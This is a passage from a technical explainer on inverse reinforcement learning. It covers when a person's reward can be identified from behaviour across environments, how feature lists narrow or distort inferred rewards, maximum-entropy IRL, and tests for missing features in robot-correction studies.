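The observer recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations. It cannot reach 2|S|, because adding a constant k to every reward raises V₁ by k/(1 − γ₁) and V₂ by k/(1 − γ₂) without changing the left side of any equation. The two rooms give four equations in four unknowns, and three of the equations are independent, as required, so the reward is identifiable. A third observation adds |S| unknowns and another set of equations, which raises the required rank to 3|S| − 1.

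Rolland and colleagues checked the condition on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held on a grid of 100 squares where moves went astray 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other, so the environments don't need to be unusual. However, the calculation used exact policies, which no one observing real people has.

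### Two discount factors, and how far apart they should be

When only the discount factor changes, there is a simpler test. Suppose the observer could add v₁ to the values in the first observation and v₂ to those in the second without disturbing any of the equations. Then, for every action a,

v₁ − v₂ = Tᵃ(γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂)

The left side does not depend on a, so from any given state, all actions must lead to the same expected next-step value of γ₁v₁ − γ₂v₂. If the actions differ enough that only a constant can satisfy this, then v₁ and v₂ must be constant, and the only ambiguity left is a harmless constant added to the reward. This can be tested by subtracting each other action's transition matrix from the first action's, stacking the differences, and checking that the resulting matrix has rank |S| − 1. In the two rooms, every row of the difference is (1, −1), so the rank is 1, which equals |S|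 − 1.

The test fails if a fault in the wiring sends the woman to a third room, C, one time in ten, whichever button she presses. Each row of the difference is now (0.9, −0.9, 0), so the rank is still 1, but the test requires a rank of 2 when there are three rooms. Her presses never affect how often she visits room C, so making her more patient doesn't show whether she likes that room.

Passing the test guarantees an answer only when the policies are known exactly. Suppose the observer had used discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51. Subtracting the equations leaves 0.01w₂ on one side, so an error of 0.05 in one of the log-odds becomes an error of 5 in w₂. With 0.5 and 0.9, the same error becomes only 0.125. An error of 0.05 is ordinary, since it is about the standard error from 2,000 button presses. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the result is only as stable as the linear equations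 behind it.

The transition probabilities may be estimates as well, and small errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't. As a safety margin, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions and each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth. This singular value measures how strongly the equations respond to the least visible change in the values, apart from the harmless constant.

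### Designing the environments

Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter who controls the environment completely can find a person's reward with very few experiments. They assume that the person is perfectly optimal and that her reward depends only on her state.

The experimenter first runs a knockout tournament to find the state the person likes best. He pairs the states and, in each one, lets her choose between staying there and moving to its partner. The state she prefers in each pair advances to the next round. A second tournament finds the worst state. He assigns the worst state a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. In every other state, he offers her a choice between staying and a gamble that sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. If she gambles, her current state is worth no more than 1 − α; if she stays, it is worth at least that.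 He adjusts α for each state and repeats the offer, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

With 1,000 states, the tournaments take at most 20 experiments, and seven more determine every reward to within 0.01. In general, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), for d states and an accuracy of ε. But each experiment reveals what the person does in every state, so 27 of them contain many thousands of individual choices.

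Most experimenters can't change the environment like this, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a maze. Suppose an animal always takes the shortest path to square x. The experimenter can't tell from this whether square y is worth nothing or just less than x. The experimenter then adds walls so that y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the animal goes to y instead. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

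Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for choosing the walls. For each possible maze, they calculate how many of the remaining compatible rewards the animal's behaviour would eliminate in the worst case, then use the maze where that number is largest. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction in n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the initial volume of possible rewards. They tested the approach on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and algorithm settings they tried gave at least one square a value that was wrong by more than 5.

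*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to noisily rational people and a fixed list of available environments. The learner sees short demonstrations instead of whole policies. It tries each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations determined least. In the two rooms, for example, raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 2 doesn't change behaviour under the original wiring but changes it a lot once the wires are swapped, so the learner should choose the swapped wiring next.

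They measure success by the total reward a machine would lose by acting on the inferred reward in the available environment where it does worst. After the initial round, their bound on this loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. For any other environment, the bound has an extra term that more data can't remove. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but that no available environment reveals.

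The experiments used simulated experts. In the main one, the learner saw 100 demonstrations and had ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. The researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 environments it had not seen. Every pair of environments differed substantially in the "evenly different" sets, while the "unevenly different" sets mixed similar environments with isolated ones.

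| Method | Loss × 100, evenly different set | Loss × 100, unevenly different set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after trying each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

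When the environments differ from one another about equally, most of the benefit comes from having several of them, and choosing among them adds little. Choice matters more when some environments are nearly redundant. The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies. With only one environment to learn from, copying the person's behavior directly did better than IRL, presumably because the IRL learner filled in the undetermined part of the reward badly and then acted on it.

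The version that performed best skips the initial round that the proof requires. Villin and colleagues say this requirement is probably too cautious. They also cannot compute how long the round should last, because that depends on the unknown reward, so they set it at a third of the demonstrations.

In a second test, with 100 small mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often picked mazes that were impossible to solve. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the squares she can reach. A simulated expert will wander indefinitely, but a real person might give up.

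### Learning from mistakes

A machine that works for someone usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a known part specific to the task, such as getting the car parked, and an unknown part that applies to all of the person's tasks, such as not blocking the neighbours' cars. For each task, the machine proposes a policy. If the policy is more than ε worse than the best one, the person objects and demonstrates what she would have done.

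The machine keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts as if the one at the centre were the person's true reward. When the person objects, her demonstration earns more than the machine's policy under her true reward but not under the reward at the centre. Her true reward must then lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the machine discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. Each mistake shrinks the volume by at least a fixed proportion, and the ellipsoid can't shrink below a certain size without excluding her true reward. The mistakes must therefore eventually stop, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

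For d unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1, the machine makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. With ten unknowns and ε = 0.1, the bound is a little over 1,000 mistakes, which is a lot for a person to object to. A better algorithm might make fewer, but Amin and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε).

A machine can make few mistakes without having found the person's reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine can copy the person's first demonstration and never err again, while knowing no more about the reward than any observer of a single environment. Its estimate of the reward is close to correct only once no possible task could produce another mistake, and a machine that doesn't choose its tasks cannot ensure this. If it can choose them, including how much reward each one gives, a binary search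 finds the person's reward to within ε using about log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states.

The scheme also relies on the person to notice mistakes. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy shouldn't count as a mistake if she doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That seems fair if the result is a mediocre cup of coffee, but less so if her car blocks in the neighbours while she isn't looking.

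### What the observer has to assume about people

The two discount factors in the first example belonged to one woman, but nobody can set a person's discount factor. In practice, an observer would probably compare an impatient person with a patient one and assume that they share a reward. Suppose the impatient person likes the button and the patient one likes the room. Their log-odds are 1 and 1.8, and the equations give w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. The observer concludes that both like the room, which is wrong about the impatient person. Larger problems usually have more equations than unknowns, so a false assumption may show up as equations with no solution, but the equations in this example do have one.

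A change in noise can also mislead the observer. If the woman who likes the button becomes more careful between the two observations, so that σ falls from 1 to 0.8, her log-odds rise to 1.25. An observer who still assumes σ = 1 estimates w₂ ≈ 0.63 and wrongly concludes that she likes room B. The methods for noisy people all assume that the observer knows the noise level. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong value adds an error to their bound in proportion to how far the person falls short of the assumed behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that the noise need not follow the exponential formula, but the observer still has to know the formula it follows.

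It is also hard for researchers to choose the environments people act in. Villin and colleagues have in mind a robotics laboratory that changes the weight or friction of an object, or a driving simulator that changes the road conditions, where the environment is easy to alter and the human operator's time is expensive. Researchers could not vary the Danish car tax at will to learn what drivers want. Rolland and colleagues suggest using changes that happen anyway, such as those in financial markets, and watching how one person adapts. This requires the person's reward to stay fixed throughout the changes, but someone whose circumstances change over several years may well come to want different things.

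### Things that nobody's actions affect

Some rewards cannot be identified even when every assumption holds. An *exogenous variable* is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its present value, not on the person's actions or the rest of the state. Weather is one example, and economists often treat customer demand and the stock market as exogenous too. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of experts can identify the reward, even up to a constant.

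Suppose the woman gets an extra k points for every step on which it rains. Her expected extra reward from any moment on is k times the expected discounted number of rainy steps to come. That number depends on whether it is raining now, but not on which button she presses. The values of all her actions in a state therefore go up by the same amount, which cancels in the formula for her choices. Moving her to a wetter climate changes the amount, but it still cancels. Rain may affect her behaviour in other ways, for instance by making the roads slippery. Watching her drive in the wet would show how she deals with slippery roads, but not whether she enjoys the rain. The reward for visits to room C could not be inferred for the same reason.

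An inferred reward can often produce the right policy in a new environment even when the true reward remains unidentified. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred from two environments is guaranteed to give the best policy in a third when observing an expert there would not narrow the possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where a random wind pushed the agent around. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts had acted under different wind patterns, observing more experts did not narrow the possible rewards, and the inferred reward produced the right policy under a new pattern.

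They found a similar result in a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. Two versions of the model, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, gave a matrix of rank 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. The transfer condition still held for shocks of size 0.6, so the observer could predict the firm's investment at that shock size.

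The agent still could not control the wind in the new grid, and the firm still could not control its productivity. But if the woman is deciding whether to move to a drier town, her choice affects how much rain she gets, and rewards that predicted the same behavior at home now make different predictions about whether she will move. Watching her longer at home will not help the observer predict her decision. He could ask her about rain or make an assumption about which rewards are possible.

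## How a fixed set of features narrows the possible rewards

A list of features is one such assumption. If the list leaves out rain, the observer has assumed that the woman gets no reward from rain, so he doesn't have to find out how much she likes it. How much a given list narrows the possible rewards depends on which features it contains. This is easiest to see geometrically.

### Where two flat sets meet

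In the two rooms, a reward consists of four numbers, one for each button in each room, so it is a point in a four-dimensional space. The rewards compatible with a noisily rational woman's behaviour form a plane in this space, with one dimension for the added constant and one for the value of room B. The *span* of the features, which is the set of all their weighted sums, is also flat. One feature gives a line through zero, and two independent features give a plane through zero.

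If her true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, it lies in both sets, and the observer can discard every reward outside their intersection. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, state this as a theorem. Let R be the set of compatible rewards, and let F be a table with a row for each state and action and a column for each feature. The compatible rewards that the features can express are

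R_f = R ∩ ran(F)

where ran(F) is the span. A second theorem does the same for the ambiguity around a single reward r. To find the rewards in the span that produce the same behaviour as r, take all the rewards that do so and intersect them with the span. The proofs are short, but the theorems turn a question about someone's preferences into linear algebra that a computer can check.

Any two compatible rewards in the two rooms differ by a potential-shaping term. Constants count as shaping, because a constant potential adds a constant to every reward. The features therefore determine the reward if and only if no nonzero weighted sum of them is a shaping term. If the only such sums are constants, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. An observer can run this test before seeing any demonstrations, because it requires only the environment and the list of features.

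The intersection can also be empty. Suppose the only feature on the list is "pressing b while already in room B", with weight w. The log-odds of pressing b are then w higher in room B than in room A. The woman presses b 73 per cent of the time in both rooms, so w would have to be 0. But a weight of 0 predicts that she presses b half the time, so no weight fits.

### Four lists for the same behaviour

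The four examples below use the usual record, in which she presses b 73 per cent of the time in both rooms, with σ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Each shows what an observer can conclude from that record with a different list of features.

| Features on the list | What the behaviour determines |
|---|---|
| In room B | The weight is 2 |
| Press b | The weight is 1 |
| In room A, in room B | The weight for B is 2 more than the weight for A |
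| In room B, press b | w_press + 0.5·w_B = 1 |

The span of either one-feature list is a line that meets the plane of compatible rewards at a single point. With both room features in the list, the compatible rewards in the span differ only by a harmless constant, which is in the span because the two features add up to 1 everywhere.

That list is the smallest case of a *state-only* reward, which depends on where the person is but not on what she does there. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for when a state-only reward can explain a policy and when that reward is unique up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the uniqueness condition is the same rank test that applies to two discount factors. One environment is enough if people's actions affect their next state in enough different ways. The two-room example passes this test, but the version with faulty wiring that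 sometimes sends the woman to room C fails it.

When the list includes both room B and button b, a whole line of rewards remains possible. Shaping with a potential of −2 in room B subtracts 1 from the weight for pressing b and adds 2 to the weight for being in room B, so the shaping term is a weighted sum of the listed features. The difference between these rewards matters because they lead to different predictions about what she will do when the electrician swaps the wires.

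Now suppose she is the woman who likes the button. An observer who lists only "in room B" finds a unique reward that fits her behaviour perfectly but is wrong. If he lists both features, her true reward is among his candidates, but he can't pick it out. A longer list that contains the right feature can therefore leave the reward less identifiable than a short list that omits it. Whether the answer is unique depends on the observer's list and the environment, so uniqueness is not evidence that he listed the right features.

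In this example she presses buttons forever, whereas the theorems of Shehab and colleagues concern people who act for a known number of steps. A reward that stays constant over time is easier to identify in their setting, because her last press depends only on w_press. Given enough episodes, two presses in each are sufficient to separate the weights, and the line of possible rewards shrinks to a point.

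### Landmarks in a grid

Shehab and colleagues tried their tests on a grid of 25 squares, where an agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves at random to a neighbouring square or stays put. It always starts from the same square and acts for 15 steps.

Even without features, the reward in the open grid is identifiable up to a constant. But this result depends on small details of the environment. For example, if the agent can never stay put, the reward is no longer identifiable. This is because, on a grid coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour of the agent's square. The agent therefore stands on black at every second step whatever it does, so its choices cannot show whether it likes black squares.

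Barriers can also make the reward harder to identify. In one version, the agent starts inside a strip that it can leave but not re-enter. In another, it starts in the bottom left corner, beside a wall that forces it up the left-hand column. In both cases, the observer can change the rewards in that strip or column without changing the predicted behaviour.

The researchers then placed a burger joint and a vehicle charging station on the grid with the wall. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of two features, each equal to minus the walking distance to one landmark. They report that this made the reward identifiable wherever they put the landmarks, and they show four placements. In three of them, any change to the weights would change behaviour, so the observer can recover the weights exactly.

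In the remaining placement, the intersection contains the constants. The paper's claim of exact recovery there too contradicts its own calculation. The span includes constants when, for example, the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then add up to 8 on every square. An agent that values both landmarks equally gets the same reward everywhere and behaves like an agent that cares about neither, so the observer can learn only the difference between the weights. The unknown constant, usually harmless, matters here because the aim was to find out how much agents value each landmark.

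These results were calculated from a known environment and an exact policy, without collecting demonstrations. The agents' true rewards were weighted sums of the two distances.

### Features together with a second environment

When a list of features and one environment don't settle the reward, the observer can add a second environment. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank condition to cover this case. Let fᵃ be the table of feature values for action a, with a row for each state and a column for each of the d features, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. For every action, stack these two blocks of rows:

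[ I − γ₁T₁ᵃ  −(I − γ₂T₂ᵃ)  0 ]

[ I − γ₁T₁ᵃ  0  −fᵃ ]

The upper block requires both observations to imply the same reward. The lower block requires that reward to be a weighted sum of the features. The unknowns are the values of the states in each environment and the d weights, 2|S| + d numbers in all. If the features cannot produce a constant reward and the matrix has rank 2|S| + d, the observer can recover the reward exactly. If the features can produce a constant reward, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| + d − 1.

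If the observer watches the woman before and after the electrician swaps the wires, the matrix for the troublesome list, "in room B" and "press b", has eight rows, six columns and rank 6. The two observations together therefore determine both weights.

A second environment can also reveal a bad list of features. If she likes the button and the list contains only "in room B", her behaviour under the original wiring requires a weight of 2, while her behaviour after the swap requires −2. No single weight fits both, so the intersection is empty and the observer knows that something is wrong, which he could not have known from one environment alone.

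Rolland and colleagues observe that the smaller the set of features, the easier the reward is to identify. Deleting a feature can only shrink the span, so it never adds ambiguity. For example, when rain is one of the features, the observer can't identify the reward from any number of environments. If rain is removed, the rank condition may well hold, but he has learned nothing new about how she feels about rain. If he then predicts whether she will move to a drier town, he will be relying on his assumption that she doesn't care about rain.

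### What matching feature totals delivers

The best-known feature-based algorithms are older than these theorems and were mostly built to imitate an expert. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, only has to match the expert's discounted feature totals.

Matching the totals does not determine the weights. Gleave and Toyer note that many sets of weights generally lead to policies with the same totals. For example, if a woman who acts optimally always presses b, every pair of weights for which w_press + 0.5·w_B is at least zero fits her totals, including when both weights are zero.

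Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL in 2008 as an answer to this ambiguity. In their model, a trajectory τ with feature totals f(τ) has probability

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the exponentials for all possible trajectories. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) derives the same formula from the other direction. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's feature totals, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most random. The weights are then the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints, and each one measures how strongly its constraint pulls the distribution away from pure chance.

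To find the weights, an algorithm maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. If f̄ is the average of the observed totals, the average log-likelihood is w·f̄ − log Z(w), and its gradient is

f̄ − E_w[f(τ)]

This is the observed total for each feature minus the total that the current weights predict, so an algorithm that follows it adjusts the weights until the totals match.

When outcomes depend on chance, the formula wrongly weighs whole trajectories as though the person could choose how chance events turn out. Suppose the faulty lift takes a woman to floor 1, worth 2 to her, or floor 2, worth −2, with equal probability. The lift is worth 0 on average, the same as staying put, but the 2008 formula predicts that she takes it 79 per cent of the time. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the later version, assumes her choices depend only on what has happened so far, and it predicts 50 per cent.

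### When the maximum-entropy weights are unique

The likelihood has a single peak only if every change in the weights changes the predicted behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make this precise for the causal version with a finite number of steps, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Two sets of weights predict the same behaviour if and only if the loss is flat along the line between them. The flat directions are the same for all weights, so they depend on the environment and the features, not on the person. If there are no flat directions, the best weights within a bounded range are unique. The bound is needed for cases like the woman who always presses b. Her record contains no mistakes, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weight for pressing b grows, and without a limit the algorithm never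 finishes.

In the endless two-room problem, the weights on the features "in room B" and "press b" have a flat direction, because lowering w_press by 1 while raising w_B by 2 does not change the resulting policy.

Maximising causal entropy selects a single policy, but every pair of weights on the line w_press + 0.5·w_B = 1 leads to that policy, with the same entropy and likelihood, so neither quantity can choose between the pairs. Some accounts that describe entropy as the rule that breaks such ties are therefore only partly right. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, states that the method resolves the ambiguity by choosing, from all the weights that match the totals, those that maximise causal entropy.

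Maximum-entropy IRL software still returns only one reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, observe that the method implicitly picks whichever of the most likely rewards the optimiser happens to return. In the two-room example, an algorithm that starts with both weights at zero and takes small steps finishes with 0.8 for pressing b and 0.4 for being in room B. These weights imply that she mildly likes both and will press b 65 per cent of the time after the swap. The woman who likes the button would press b 73 per cent of the time, and the woman who likes the room 27 per cent.

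A programmer can change this answer without noticing, just by changing the units of a feature. If he records "in room B" as 10 instead of 1, the same algorithm returns a reward of 0.04 for each press and 1.92 for each step in room B, and now predicts 28 per cent. The data and the span of the features are identical in both runs.

The software also returns weights when the intersection is empty. Given only the feature "pressing b while already in room B", and episodes that start in room A, it returns a weight of about 1.05. This weight matches the total for that feature and predicts that she presses b 59 per cent of the time in room A and 81 per cent in room B. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that, with such a list, more demonstrations lead the algorithm towards the weights whose predictions come closest to the real behaviour. The extra demonstrations don't bring it closer to a true reward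 outside the span.

### Excluding rewards and preferring rewards

Lazzati and colleagues distinguish several responses to the ambiguity. Researchers can add constraints that rule out some rewards, use a heuristic to pick one of the compatible rewards, or keep the whole compatible set. Limiting the reward to a list of features is a constraint. People often combine it with margins, priors or sparsity, which are heuristics for choosing among the rewards that remain.

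Margin methods choose the reward under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the largest margin. For an optimal woman with both features on the list and weights limited to between −1 and 1, the margin is w_press + 0.5·w_B, so the method sets both weights to 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls margin methods highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives. Margin methods can't help with a noisily rational woman, because her choice frequencies already fix the gap between the values of her actions, so every compatible reward has the same margin.

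A Bayesian observer might start with a bell-curve prior on each weight, centred on zero. With enough data, his most probable weights are 0.8 and 0.4, the same as the algorithm's. All the rewards on the line predict the data equally well, so only his prior determines which one he finds most probable, and watching her for longer in the same rooms won't change it.

Sparsity means preferring a reward with few non-zero weights. A reward for only the button and a reward for only the room each use one feature, so counting features gives a tie. Many algorithms instead minimise the sum of the absolute weights, which favours the button because its weight is 1 and the room's is 2. If the programmer records "in room B" as 10 instead of 1, the room's weight falls to 0.2 and these algorithms favour the room.

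Sparsity makes more sense when it reflects something the observer knows. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study rewards that may change over time, and look for the compatible reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes. Suppose a woman presses b 73 per cent of the time until her final press, when she chooses at random. She might like the button and lose interest at the end, or she might like room B throughout. The algorithm prefers the second account because it requires no change in reward, which is sensible if her tastes are stable.

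New evidence can overturn an observer's preference for certain weights, but not a restriction on which features the observer can consider. An observer whose prior favoured 0.8 and 0.4 will abandon those weights after watching her long enough with the wires swapped, but one whose list contains only "in room B" can never conclude that she likes the button, whatever she does.

Keeping the whole compatible set avoids both kinds of commitment, but estimating it can require many observations when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, for an optimal expert whose policy is unknown, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even when the rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. They propose scoring individual candidate rewards by how far the expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under each one, which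 remains feasible in very large environments.

### The price of a longer list

A list of features can be too short to express any preference that fits the expert's choices. Lazzati and colleagues show that if no weighted sum of the features separates the actions an optimal expert takes from those she rejects, the only reward left is zero everywhere. For example, a diner might always order the middle-priced of three wines when price is the only feature. A positive weight favours the most expensive wine and a negative weight favours the cheapest, so the observer must conclude that she has no preference among them. If the observer adds the square of the price as a feature, he can represent a preference for the middle-priced wine.

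Each feature added to the list lets it describe more kinds of people, but may also create a flat direction, a change in the weights that leaves the policy the same. In an endless problem with n states and k actions, behavior in one environment can't determine more than n × (k − 1) weights, because a noisily rational policy has only that many independent action probabilities. The economists' anchor action reaches this limit exactly, since fixing one action's reward at zero in every state amounts to listing a separate feature for each of the other actions in each state.

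Longer feature lists also need more data. When the true reward is a weighted sum of the features and the environment is deterministic, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that the squared error in the weights is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations, and that no method can do substantially better. Their error measure gives little importance to weights that barely affect behaviour, so an individual weight can be far off even when the measured error is small.

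Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared feature lists on three simulated control tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a two-link arm called Acrobot. Their full list contained every measurement of the state and all the squares and products of those measurements. They selected a shorter list from it by applying a statistical test to the demonstrations. For each list, they ran maximum-entropy IRL on 100 or 200 expert trajectories, trained a policy on the inferred reward, and scored the policy with the task's true reward. The table gives average scores over ten test runs, and higher scores are better.

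| Features | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State measurements only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| Full list | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by the test | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

On the pole task, the selected features did far better than the full list that contained them. The researchers suggest that noise or chance correlations misled the algorithm when it had more features to fit. On the other two tasks, the full list did about as well as the selection. The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks, even though the researchers had revised them repeatedly.

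These scores measure how well the policies perform in the environment where the experts acted. They are only weak evidence that the rewards are correct. In the pole task the true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. No weighted sum of the measurements, squares and products can equal 1 throughout, because they are all zero when the pole is still and upright in the centre. The inferred reward was therefore wrong, yet the policy scored 455 out of 500. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn transport planners that a reward can reproduce the routes drivers take today without predicting what they will do when a road closes or a toll goes up.

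## Detecting a missing feature and having a person teach it

Nobody can list in advance everything people will care about when they share a kitchen with a robot. If the list omits something, people will eventually guide or push the robot in ways that no weights on the listed features explain well. Researchers have built algorithms that check for this poor fit, and others that let a person teach the robot the missing feature.

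### Low rationality as a warning sign

Most IRL methods fix the noise level σ before they see any data. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimated it along with the weights and used it to check whether the feature list was missing something. The paper uses β = 1/σ, which is zero for someone who acts at random and large for someone who is nearly optimal. A person should look fairly rational under some set of weights if the list contains what she cares about, so if she looks close to random under every set, the list probably lacks something.

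Suppose she demonstrates a trajectory x with feature totals Φ(x). The maximum-entropy formula, with β added, gives it the probability

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′))

where θ stands for the weights and the sum runs over all the trajectories x′ she could have chosen. The minus sign is there because the features are costs, such as closeness to a laptop. The algorithm starts with a prior probability b(θ, β) for each combination of weights and rationality. It multiplies each one by the probability of the demonstration, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

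b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Because larger weights and a higher β have the same effect, the researchers require the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes β comparable across sets of weights. The algorithm raises an alarm if, for every set of weights, the most probable β is below a threshold.

Suppose the woman in the two rooms likes the button, but the observer's list of features contains only "in room B". Under the original wiring, a weight of 1 and a β of 2 fit her behaviour perfectly, so there is no alarm. After the electrician swaps the wires, no single weight fits her presses from both before and after the swap. If the observer pools equal numbers of each, the most probable β is zero whether the weight is 1 or −1, and the alarm goes off. The test therefore needs varied behaviour, just as identifying the weights does.

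### Trying the test on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tried the test on JACO, a robot arm with seven joints. The three features on their list were how fast the arm moved, how far the cup in its hand was from the table, and how close it came to a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand from a cupboard shelf to the table. The algorithm compared 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. It used 1,500 computer-generated trajectories to represent everything people could have done instead.

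| What the researchers asked people to do | On the list? | What the algorithm inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β under every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high β for avoiding the laptop |
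| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

The first two rows are what the researchers hoped for. Even in the first row, though, it is hard to say how low β must be to cause concern. One good demonstration gave a β of 100, the top of the range, while all 12 together gave about 1, because two people had let the cup come too close to the laptop. The threshold has to allow for ordinary clumsiness, and the researchers suggest setting it using a few simulated trajectories.

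In the third row, a listed feature hid the missing one. From the new starting position, some people's paths avoided the laptop as well as their own bodies, so the algorithm inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Others took a shorter path that didn't avoid the laptop, and for them β was low. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, although avoiding the laptop was still slightly favored. If everyone had taken the longer path, the data would not have revealed the mistake.

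The fourth row shows the opposite problem. The table feature added up the cup's height at every point on the path, so the best demonstration by this measure lowers the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like noise. A robot that saw only one such demonstration might ask about a feature it already had. The question would arguably be fair, since the feature's formula was not what people meant by keeping a cup close to the table.

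A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that a listed feature has the wrong formula. Bobu and colleagues add that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a fault in the Boltzmann model itself. In these experiments no weight could be negative, so someone who wanted the cup high above the table would also have looked irrational.

A missing feature can also be mistaken for slight noise. This is more likely with longer or more flexible feature lists, because they provide more ways to explain any one demonstration. The researchers' remedy is to use more data and more varied data, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of it.

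### Judging a single push

People also correct robots by pushing them in the middle of a task, and the robot then has to respond within moments. Updating the probability of every combination of θ and β takes too long for this. Bobu and colleagues instead look at how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people dislike effort. Suppose the only listed feature is height above the table. If a person presses down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 0.5, she wastes little effort, and the difference in the brackets is 0.25. If she presses down with a force of 1 and sideways with a force of 3, the difference is 9, and β̂ is 1/36 as large. In the second case, she was probably trying to change something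 other than the height.

Twelve more people each gave the arm single pushes to correct a feature that the researchers had named. The researchers then calculated β̂ with different lists of features and found that it was significantly higher when the list included the feature being corrected. They used these data to estimate how likely a given β̂ is when the feature is listed and when it is missing. The robot can then weight what it learns from a push by the probability that the push concerned a listed feature.

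In a further study, another 12 participants corrected the robot's path on four tasks, using both this method and an older one that learns fully from every push. On the two tasks where the relevant feature was missing, the new method ended significantly closer to the feature totals of the path people were trying to teach. On the other two, it made no significant difference. With the new method, participants also reported less need to undo changes they had not asked for, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push its features can't explain avoids learning the wrong thing but doesn't learn what the person wanted.

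### Teaching a feature with traces

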